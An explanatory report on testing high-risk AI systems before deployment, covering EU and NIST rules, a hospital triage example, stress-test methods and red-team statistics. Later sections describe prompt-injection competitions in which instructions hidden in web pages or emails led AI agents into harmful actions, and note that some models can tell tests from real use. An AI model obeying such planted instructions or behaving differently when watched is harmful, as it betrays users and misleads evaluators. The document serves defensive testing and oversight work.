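# Red-teaming and stress-testing high-risk AI systems before deployment

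## What a pre-deployment gate is and which systems need one

A pre-deployment gate is a checkpoint that an AI system cannot pass until someone with authority has reviewed specified evidence and approved the next step. Companies and public bodies set these gates for systems whose mistakes can injure people or take away their livelihood, such as software that screens benefit claims, ranks patients in an emergency department or drives a car. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also use gates. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which people try to make the system fail before it handles real cases.

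These tests take two main forms. Red-teaming is a search for failures by people or programs acting as an adversary or a careless user. Someone red-teaming a benefits system might hide an instruction to the software inside an uploaded letter, or enter the rent in the income box as a tired applicant might. A scenario stress test runs the system under difficult conditions, such as missing data, unusual cases or heavy load. A stress test of the benefits system could simulate the busiest morning of the year with a tenth of the tax records missing. Red-teamers improvise and probe apparent weaknesses, so their work mostly shows that a failure can happen. Because stress testers set the conditions and can repeat them after every repair, they can also estimate how often a failure happens, but only under those conditions.

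Red-teaming and stress-testing are both used to find failure modes. A failure mode is a particular way in which the system goes wrong, with its cause and its effect. For example, when the tax record is missing, the software reads the income as zero and approves a claim that a caseworker should have seen. A tester can count how often this happens, and an engineer can try to repair it. "The software is inaccurate" is too vague to be a failure mode.

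From there the gate runs through five steps.

1. Test. Red-teamers and stress testers run the system and collect its failure modes.
2. Rate. Reviewers give each failure mode a risk rating, usually from its severity (how bad the harm is if the failure happens) and its likelihood (how often they expect it in a stated amount of use).
3. Compare. They set the rating, or the measured failure rate behind it, against a threshold, which is the value at which the decision changes.
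4. Decide. Whoever is in charge lets the system proceed, sends it back for mitigation (a change to the system, its safeguards or its permitted use that lowers a risk), or escalates, which means passing the decision to a person or body with more authority.
5. Record. Someone writes down the evidence, the decision, who took it, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after repairs and safeguards.

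The steps usually repeat, because a repaired system has to be tested again in case the repair broke something else. Reviewers have to set the threshold before the first step, even though they don't use it until the third. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can set it at whatever level lets the system pass, and the gate won't prevent any deployments.

### Where the parts come from

Red teams date from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, had a red and a blue team explore which contractor should get an experimental aircraft contract, so the method informed purchasing decisions almost from the start. Computer security later adopted it. A security red team breaks into its client's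 networks, usually without warning the staff who defend them, and then reports how it got in. The team works for the organisation it attacks, so it cannot overrule management, even when its findings embarrass them.

Stress testing comes from engineering, where testers load a part beyond its normal capacity, often until it breaks, to find its limit and how it fails. Airworthiness rules generally require a fatigue test of this kind before a large aircraft can be certified. A European research project called STREST applied the idea to refineries, dams, pipelines and ports, using a method much like a gate. The engineers agree on goals, run the test, compare the calculated risk with a level they consider acceptable, and give the site a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

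Bank regulators do something similar on paper, calculating whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe but plausible shock, such as a market crash or a jump in unemployment. In the European Banking Authority's 2014 exercise, 25 banks failed. The chief economist of Saxo Bank nonetheless dismissed the authority's tests as "a walk in the park". The same complaint applies to AI tests, because a pass means little if the chosen scenarios were easy.

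The pre-deployment gate draws most on the product release review, a meeting before launch where managers go through the open defects and decide whether to ship. Red teams and stress testers produce findings, and the release review adds a person who can refuse to ship.

### What "high-risk" means in European law

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose. In ordinary speech, the term describes a system that fails often or badly. A system that screens benefits applications is therefore high-risk under the Act even if it has an excellent record.

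An AI system can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the law on medical devices. A system is high-risk under this annex if it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, tightened the definition of a safety component, so a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency does not serve a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. Cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery are in a separate part of the annex. The Act's testing duties do not bind their makers directly. Instead, the EU is to write matching requirements into the laws on each kind of product.

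The uses listed in Annex III include hiring, credit scoring, policing and access to public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of software that is and is not high-risk. Software that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit is high-risk even though a human case handler takes over every flagged file, because the flag determines who faces delay and further scrutiny. Software that translates the same applications is exempt from the duties because a translation does not decide whether anyone is eligible. Emergency-department software that ranks patients by priority, without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis, is also high-risk.

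The translation tool is exempt under a provision of the Act for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. The provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) decides whether this exemption applies to its own product. It has to document its reasoning before launch, and national authorities can request the document. So the company that wants to sell a system often makes the first decision, whether the system needs to pass this legal test at all. Frontier models come under separate rules, in the EU and elsewhere.

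### The testing duty in Article 9

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks that could arise from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then, in order of preference, design risks out as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

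Two paragraphs turn this into something like a gate. Under paragraph 5, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable". Under paragraph 8, the provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric is the quantity the testers measure, such as the share of eligible claimants whom the software rejects. A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may happen. Such a limit is more suitable for software that learns from data than a rule that it must never err, which no finite test could confirm. Because the thresholds must be "prior defined", the provider may not choose them after seeing the results.

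Together, these paragraphs mean that a provider whose system misses the required thresholds has to improve it or keep it off the market. The provider sets those thresholds itself, and Article 9 specifies no failure rate, minimum number of test cases or level of statistical confidence. Testing under real-world conditions is optional. The word "red-teaming" does not appear in the article, though a provider probably cannot estimate foreseeable misuse without having somebody attempt it. Paragraph 3 also limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

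Paragraph 5 also does not specify who judges what is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and for most Annex III uses nobody outside the company has to confirm that judgement before launch. Under the European Union regulation, outside assessors' remit within that annex currently covers only biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by their bodies. Other authorities can intervene once the product is on sale, after it has passed the gate.

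Technical standards were supposed to supply much of the missing detail, but they are late. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, citing delays in the standards, the guidance and the creation of national authorities. As of December 2026, Article 9 has been enacted but does not yet bind any provider.

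Some systems will stay exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling it without new obligations until the design changes significantly. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system of a 2027 design in 2029, and the vendor would not have to test it under Article 9. Vendors that update their software every few weeks may lose the exemption quickly, although the rule also gives them a reason to leave an old design alone.

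### The go/no-go determination in the NIST framework

The United States has no general law of this kind. The best-known US counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern (set up roles and policies), map (understand the system and its setting), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results).

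The framework uses the phrase "go/no-go" in its map function, for an initial decision, before any serious testing, about whether to design, develop or deploy the system at all. Writers on the subject often apply the phrase to Manage 1.1 instead. In that later step, which follows measurement, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". An organisation that follows the whole framework therefore decides whether to proceed at least twice, first based on the idea and later based on the evidence from measurement.

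Three other items complete the gate. Measure 2.6 requires the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely when made to operate beyond its knowledge limits. Manage 1.3 lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), avoid it or accept it. Under Manage 1.4, the organisation documents the residual risk for downstream buyers and users.

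NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) also sets no threshold. It states that the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and that organisations should define a reasonable one themselves where no law or industry guideline supplies it. If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent significant harm or a danger of catastrophe, development and deployment should stop until people can manage those risks sufficiently. However, each organisation decides what counts as unacceptable. Because the framework is voluntary, an organisation may also adopt some of its items and skip others, including Manage 1.1.

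NIST's *Manage* guidance, part of a companion playbook, explains Manage 1.1 as a formal weighing of a system's negative risks against its benefits, starting from the possibility that AI is the wrong tool for the task. Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly include this weighing. Under Manage 1.1, a safe system that does nothing useful should fail the gate, and a system with a troubling failure rate might pass if the current way of doing the work is worse.

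NIST is now revising the framework. Its page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) cites a July 2025 White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics affects the decision to proceed. A separate NIST draft on testing, open for public comment until October 2026, takes the same approach as the framework. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

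### An example: ranking emergency patients

Both texts leave the choice of a number to the developer or the user. As an illustration of that choice, a hypothetical hospital network treats 200,000 emergency patients a year, or about 550 a day. Nurses at the entrance now decide who needs a doctor first. The network wants to buy software that uses the details a nurse enters to rank patients by urgency.

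The dangerous failure is when the software ranks an urgent patient as non-urgent. The patient's condition then gets worse in the waiting room. The network's doctors and managers agree that this error may happen to no more than 1 in 10,000 patients. With 200,000 patients a year, that allows at most 20 cases a year. These numbers are illustrative and are not a clinical standard.

The limit counts failures against all patients, most of whom are not urgent. If one patient in ten were urgent, there would be 20,000 urgent patients a year, and the same 20 failures would be 1 in 1,000 urgent patients rather than 1 in 10,000 of all patients. A threshold has to state its denominator, because a vendor would presumably prefer to quote the lower rate. The limit also covers only urgent patients the software misses. Software that called everybody urgent would meet it and be useless, so the network also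 needs a limit on false alarms, or a judgement under something like Manage 1.1 that the tool does its job.

Whether 20 a year is strict or lax depends on how often the nurses make the same mistake today, which the network may not know. NIST lists human baselines among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because a system meant to replace or assist human judgement needs one for comparison, and people and software perform the task differently.

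If the software only prioritises patients and makes no clinical assessment, it matches the European Commission's example for Annex III, and in the EU the vendor would have to run the Article 9 tests from 2 December 2027. Software that also assessed or diagnosed patients would probably count as a medical device and could fall under Annex I as well. In either case the vendor, as provider, is responsible for the testing. The vendor's thresholds need not match the hospital network's. A limit of 1 in 5,000 could satisfy Article 9 if the vendor could defend it as appropriate to the purpose, but it would allow the software to rank 40 urgent patients a year as non-urgent, twice as many as the network's doctors and managers agreed to. The network therefore needs its own gate before it switches the software on.

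## How scenarios and attacks are designed to expose failures

The hospital network has set its limit at 1 wrongly ranked urgent patient in 10,000, and it now needs tests that could show the software breaking that limit. Testers can run last year's patients through the software, but most were ordinary cases on ordinary days, and none came from a hospital that has not opened yet. Testers therefore also work backwards from the harm they want to prevent, a method engineers call hazard analysis. They take a bad outcome, ask what could cause it, then what could cause that, and stop when they reach a condition they can set up in a test.

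### From a list of harms to a list of tests

In the hospital's case, the harm is that a patient gets worse in the waiting room after the software ranks him as non-urgent. The testers can work backwards from this harm to a possible cause, such as the nurse being unable to take a blood pressure reading and the software treating the empty field as a normal one. This gives them a scenario to test, in which an urgent patient has no blood pressure reading. They can also work forwards, taking each field on the nurse's screen and asking what happens if it is empty or wrong. This finds faults that nobody had connected with a harm.

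Existing categories help testers notice failures they would otherwise leave out. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), from the driverless-car company Waymo, sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. In a hospital, rough equivalents would be a server crash, a wrong rank, and a correct rank on a screen that no nurse can see from the desk. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business software, calls testing without a taxonomy of failures "operationally weak". Its own taxonomy includes two problems that a team made up only of doctors might overlook: deliberate manipulation, and poor coordination between the parts of a system, such as information lost when one component hands a task to another.

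A scenario becomes a test once testers have written down enough for someone else to repeat it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists what to specify: what the attacker can do, the system's starting state, the input or manipulation, the expected effect, the observed behaviour and the objective that the behaviour violates. Tests without an attacker need all of these except the first. AI systems can respond differently to the same input, so a system that passes 70% of its runs will usually pass a single check. Testers may therefore have to run each test several times, with more runs where the harm is severe or the behaviour varies a lot.

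The table gives six invented scenarios for the hospital software, one for each kind of difficulty that testers commonly vary. Emergency doctors would have to confirm the right answer in each.

| What the testers vary | Scenario | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong inputs | A feverish, confused man of 70 arrives while the blood pressure monitor is broken, so the nurse leaves the field empty. | The software ranks him lower than it does with his true, very low reading. |
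| Rare groups | A woman who gave birth two weeks ago has a severe headache and high blood pressure, which can signal a dangerous complication. | The software ranks her as it would any other patient with a headache. |
| Changed population | The network opens a hospital in a retirement town, where more patients have serious infections without a fever. | The software misses a larger share of urgent patients than at the existing hospitals. |
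| Overload | After a coach crash, 60 people reach one hospital within half an hour. | New arrivals stay unranked and the software gives no warning. |
| Hostile users | Patients with minor injuries recite symptoms they found online in order to move up the queue. | Their false answers delay an urgent patient beyond the permitted wait. |
| Staff who trust the output too much | In a rehearsal, the organisers make the software give a plainly urgent patient a low rank. | The nurse sends the patient to the waiting room without questioning the rank. |

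Testers can use each row as a template for hundreds of tests. In the first row, they can remove a different reading, replace the empty field with a zero or with yesterday's value, or make the man younger. They can also make him gradually less ill until the software stops ranking him as urgent, then ask the doctors whether that cutoff is right.

The test in the last row is more expensive because its subjects are nurses. A program can test the software on thousands of invented patients overnight, but measuring how often nurses overrule a bad rank requires nurses working a realistic shift. If the network skips this test, it may count "a nurse checks every rank" as a safeguard without knowing whether the check works.

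### Changing one attribute at a time

Most of these tests need a right answer, but doctors do not always agree on how urgent a case is. A paired test does not need one. Testers submit the same patient's case twice, changing one detail that should make no difference, such as the patient's name or whether he has a home address. If the rank changes, at least one of the two ranks is wrong, even if the testers do not know which.

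In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using paired cases that had right answers to compare against. They wrote 30 clinical cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. Three physicians assigned each case one of four levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and anchoring, a cue in the text that could pull the answer in one direction. They tested each of the 60 case descriptions with 16 combinations of these factors, collecting 960 responses.

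The AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the product rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than physicians had, and 65% of the non-urgent cases as too urgent. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke but underrated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), so a tester who tried only textbook cases would have passed it.

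Comparing the pairs showed that playing down the symptoms in the text caused the recommendation to shift towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That ratio would raise a 5% chance of an answer that understated the urgency to about 38%. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect.

That last result is weak evidence of fairness, because a test of this size can miss small differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a much larger study by Omar and colleagues, which gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient identities, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental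 health assessment about six to seven times as often. The two studies tested different systems on different questions, so they do not contradict each other. A hospital that wants to rule out such effects should use many more than 60 cases.

Paired tests work only when the changed detail is irrelevant. Sex and age often matter in medicine. For example, abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy, and a good system should respond to that. Doctors therefore have to decide before the test which pairs should match, and even matching answers can both be wrong.

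### How much of the space the tests cover

If the nurse enters eight measurements, each of which can be right, wrong or missing, there are 6,561 possible combinations. Adding ten age bands, two sexes, fifty main complaints and four levels of crowding raises the total to about 26 million, not counting cases where the patient lies. At one test per second, running them all once would take ten months.

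Coverage is the share of such a scenario space that the tests have covered. It depends on how the testers defined the space, so a team that left out crowding can report full coverage without testing crowded conditions. Testers who cannot test every combination may instead require every pair of settings to occur together at least once, which here takes at least 500 tests because there are 500 pairings of complaint and age band. This would expose a failure that needs two conditions, such as a particular complaint in a very old patient, but could miss one that needs three. For measurements on a continuous scale, testers can use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal slices and draws one value from every slice.

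Scenario tests and attacks do not prove that a system will always behave as required. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) defines testing as checking that a system behaves as required under selected conditions, and verification as proving that it does so under all conditions. Verification becomes impractical as systems grow, especially when the manufacturer keeps the inner workings secret, as vendors of hospital software usually do.

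An engineer who loads a simple beam with the heaviest permitted weight can infer that it will hold lighter ones. That inference generally fails for automated driving, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), because an autopilot that passes the most critical test may still fail an easier one. The same could happen with the hospital software. It might safely refuse to rank a patient with five missing readings and call a nurse, but when only one reading is missing, it might fill in a normal value and rank the patient anyway.

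Tests can cover the important parts of the space better if testers choose each one based on the results so far. In an experiment for *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), researchers worsened a simulated AI system's answers to parts of a set of science questions, then compared ways of choosing which questions to ask. Across 100 simulated repetitions, adaptive methods found the damaged parts far more often than methods that fixed their plan in advance, but the more adaptive methods needed substantially more observations. A system can pass a weak audit quickly, and readers may mistake that pass for evidence of robustness.

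### Letting a program search for the failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that uses a program to search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A disturbance is anything in the system's surroundings that varies by chance, such as a gust of wind, a pilot's turn or, in a hospital, a mistyped age. The method needs a simulator containing the system, and a model of how probable each disturbance is.

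In symbols, x_t is the disturbance at time step t, s_t is the state of the simulation at that step, and p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of that disturbance in that state. The program solves this problem:

maximise Σ log p(x_t | s_t), subject to the last state being a failure.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which the program can compute one step at a time. The sequence with the highest sum is also the most probable.

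For example, suppose a blood pressure reading is missing for 1 patient in 20 and a nurse mistypes the age of 1 in 100. If the two are independent, both happen to 1 patient in 2,000, and the natural logarithms of their probabilities add up to about −7.6. A server fault that affects 1 patient in 10,000 scores −9.2. If either the two mishaps together or the server fault alone makes the software misrank an urgent patient, the search should return the two mishaps because they are five times as likely, though a team brainstorming might well have thought of the server first.

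The program finds such sequences by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many sequences and favours choices that earned a high score before. It scores each attempt in three parts:

- At every step it receives log p(x_t | s_t), so improbable disturbances cost it more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed reward.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing. This tells it which safe runs were nearly failures and deserve another look.

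Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and supplied the software in a form that hid its internal state. They searched for failures in the form of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

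A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations on each, found near-collisions in 18. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react, so the one told to climb was by then below the other. In 100 encounters among three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions. Several came from contradictory coordination messages, after which all three aircraft followed the same climb rate and never separated vertically. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

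The encounters began from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the program then steered them towards one, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Estimating how often a system fails is a separate task with its own methods, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains. The other 82 encounters are also hard to interpret, because a near-collision may have been impossible from those starting positions or the search may have missed one.

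The same search can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for cases in which only one of them failed. They simulated 27,000 paths to look for failures of ACAS X alone and found 28 near-collisions, then 27,000 to look for failures of TCAS alone and found 39. A safer system can therefore still fail where the old one did not, and a buyer would want to see those cases before switching. A hospital could use the method to compare the old and new versions whenever its vendor sends an update.

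Sitorus and colleagues have since adapted the method to ships, using a program that steers several vessels towards one with a collision-avoidance system. The trained program remained effective against another version of that system, so a team need not start again after every repair.

Programs that search for failures tend to settle on a single failure mode, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), so testers have to fix or exclude the first failure they find and search again, or use methods that sample many kinds of failure. The results also depend on the probabilities in the model, and a hospital that has never counted its typing errors would have to guess how likely they are. Lee and colleagues judged some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results to be even rarer than their model implied.

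### Planning a red-team exercise

A disturbance model describes accidents, not an attacker who studies the software and picks an input that defeats it, however improbable that input is in ordinary use. Red-teamers play this attacker, starting with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into three parts: the criteria for a successful attack, the range of goals attackers may have, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and information. For the hospital, one threat model might describe a patient who wants to be seen sooner and can only talk to the nurse. Another might describe a criminal who wants to disrupt the department and has stolen a staff password. The hospital would need different testers and different repairs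 for each threat.

Without a specific threat model, testers tend to attack whatever is easiest. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six published exercises and found that broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Some testers with limited time then kept attacking the same weak spot, because it reliably produced results, and left harder areas untouched.

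The choice of testers also shapes the findings. Feffer and colleagues distinguish between handpicked experts, crowds recruited online or at events, and language models that attack other models. Crowds usually worked against a time limit and saw only what an ordinary user sees. Experts had more time and sometimes received versions without safeguards. Testing those versions shows what the model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards. Testers' professions also affect which failures they can find, since in a hospital a security specialist knows how to steal a password and an emergency nurse knows which fields her colleagues skip on a busy night.

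In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) combined clinical and technical knowledge. Teams drawn from 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students and technical professionals wrote 376 realistic clinical requests and looked for unsafe, false, biased or privacy-breaching answers from four versions of ChatGPT. Six medically trained reviewers then re-examined the results. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate, and about half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors. Because the participants were trying to provoke failures, this rate does not estimate how often the models failed in ordinary use. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but others can reuse the method and run the same requests on newer ones.

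Programs can now do much of the attacking. The attacking program in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) revises each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. In tests on simulated customer-management software, no single type of attack dominated, and the program's success rate rose from about 37% at the first iteration to over 85% within three and nearly 100% after ten. An evaluation that stops after one attempt per goal can therefore make a system look much safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. People still need to decide which goals matter and think of attacks that the program's designers did not include.

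Test scenarios also need to be realistic, because some frontier models can tell a test from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

### Agreeing on violations and grading the results

Two people can read the same exchange and disagree about whether the system failed. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI tries to settle this before testing begins. Its graders first score how harmful the request is without reading the response, because a harmless answer can make a request look innocent in hindsight. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. For example, giving a working scanner to a user who asked for help checking his own code is a finding of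 medium seriousness, but it becomes critical if he named a target.

The graders also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because otherwise a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

Definitions can change a result substantially. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of published studies, found that rates of under-triage (rating urgent cases as less urgent than they are) ranged from 2% to 17.2%. The lowest rate may be partly due to that study's stricter definition, which counted only cases involving harm. The hospital network therefore has to set its definition, like its threshold, before it sees any results.

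Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that graders judged successful. Chouldechova and colleagues show three ways this number misleads.

An attack's measured success rate depends partly on the number of tries. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tester tries it 392 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. In one published comparison, one method had 392 tries per goal and its rival had one. Researchers also put plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, with no special technique. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 sophisticated methods.

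Poorly chosen requests also distort test results. One widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the set's ten requests on political activity. A model that answered the other nine would look dangerous when it was only being helpful.

Graders also make mistakes, and most large exercises now use a language model as the grader. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

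(share of real violations caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each system. A buyer relying on these figures would choose the second system, even though both are equally vulnerable to the attacks. The remedy is to have people check a separate sample of grades for each system.

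### Attacks on the model and attacks on the system

A red team can attack the model alone, by typing requests and grading the replies, or the whole product, including the databases, documents and tools connected to the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, treats attacks on complete systems as the core of the work.

Testing only the chat window can miss the more effective attacks on AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, describes a spring 2025 competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked such agents. The agents ran on 22 frontier models in 44 simulated workplaces, each with written criteria for success. Automated graders judged the attacks first, and entrants could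 appeal to human experts. Attacks through the chat window succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks that hid instructions in outside material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1%.

The organisers reported that, across all kinds of attack, 12.7% of sessions had a successful attack. About 62,000 of the competition's 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The two rates differ because a session could contain many attempts.

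Gray Swan AI's later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), had 464 participants, 13 frontier models and 41 scenarios. Of 272,000 attempted attacks, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. This rate is slightly lower than in the earlier competition, but that may not mean the models were more secure, because the organisers had made the task harder. Attackers had to trigger a harmful action through outside material and leave no clue in the agent's final reply. In both competitions, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so a buyer cannot count on an upgrade to solve the problem.

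For the hospital, the equivalent of outside material would be a referral letter or ambulance report that the software reads automatically. Red-teamers can also target the people who work with the software. One might phone the desk, pretend to be from the vendor's support line and ask a nurse to switch off an alert. Tests of the model can't show whether the nurse would agree.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teams should start even earlier. It argues that military red-teaming was a way to challenge plans, and that companies lose most of its value when they attack only finished products. The paper proposes red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the hospital needs ranking software at all or would do better to hire another nurse. During design, it would ask how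 staff might come to rely too much on the ranks, while the screen is still easy to change. These questions don't produce a success rate, which may be one reason companies publish fewer answers to them.

### The dispute over rigour

Critics say that companies use the word "red-teaming" for too many different things and sometimes mainly for show. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, some of which were a single round and others a repeated process. Only half resulted in published examples of specific harmful behaviour, and only one team released all 38,961 of its attacks. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes a related political argument that companies point to red-teaming whenever the public worries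 about AI, while outsiders know too little about the tests to challenge a bad design or an unrepresentative team.

This evidence comes from what companies disclosed, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may do more in private, so it does not show that the testing was poor. But a hospital, regulator or patient has only the disclosures to go on, and cannot tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one if each is described in a single sentence of a press release.

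Researchers have proposed several ways to standardise red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues provide a list of questions for before, during and after an exercise, covering the version tested, the threat model, the team's composition, the resources used and who is responsible for repairs. Chouldechova and colleagues ask teams that report success rates to define what they are measuring and publish the accuracy of their graders. They exempt exercises meant only to show that a failure is possible, since one well-documented example is enough for that.

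Outsiders can also test a system. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes public exercises, including one in 2024 with NIST that enrolled 457 US residents. Outsiders have less reason to go easy on a product and may notice harms that its developers never listed. The NIST exercise was a mild trial, however, because participants tried to get bad advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. It is still unclear whether volunteers could test triage software, because testing it requires medical knowledge and access to a working copy.

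A fixed list of attacks allows fair comparisons, but developers can train their systems to withstand exactly that list, and the experiment on adaptive auditing suggests that fixed plans find fewer faults. The hospital network could keep one set of attacks unchanged, rerun it after every update, and give the rest of the time to red-teamers with no script. The reruns are needed because updates can undo good behaviour. For 81 of the 376 requests in the study by Chang and colleagues, the oldest version of ChatGPT answered acceptably and at least one newer version did not.

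Majumdar and colleagues consider red-teaming to be just for show, however skilled the attackers, unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the faults and checks that the fixes caused no new ones.

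## What test results can prove about rare failures

Suppose the hospital network's testers run 3,000 past cases through the ranking software, and the doctors who check the results find no urgent patient ranked as non-urgent. The true failure rate could still be too high. Software that fails on 1 patient in 5,000, twice the network's limit, has a 55% chance of handling 3,000 cases without a failure. The network therefore needs an upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, here 95%.

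### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the software fails on one patient. It handles that patient correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent patients with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a test with no failures would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

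p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000. That allows up to 200 misranked patients a year, ten times the network's limit. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the network needs about 30,000 clean cases, and doctors may have to check every one.

Doctors have discussed this rule since at least 1975, and drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

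One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The table shows roughly how many urgent patients the software could still misrank each year, given each test result.

| Patients tested | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 4,200 |
| 3,000 | 200 | 320 | 420 |
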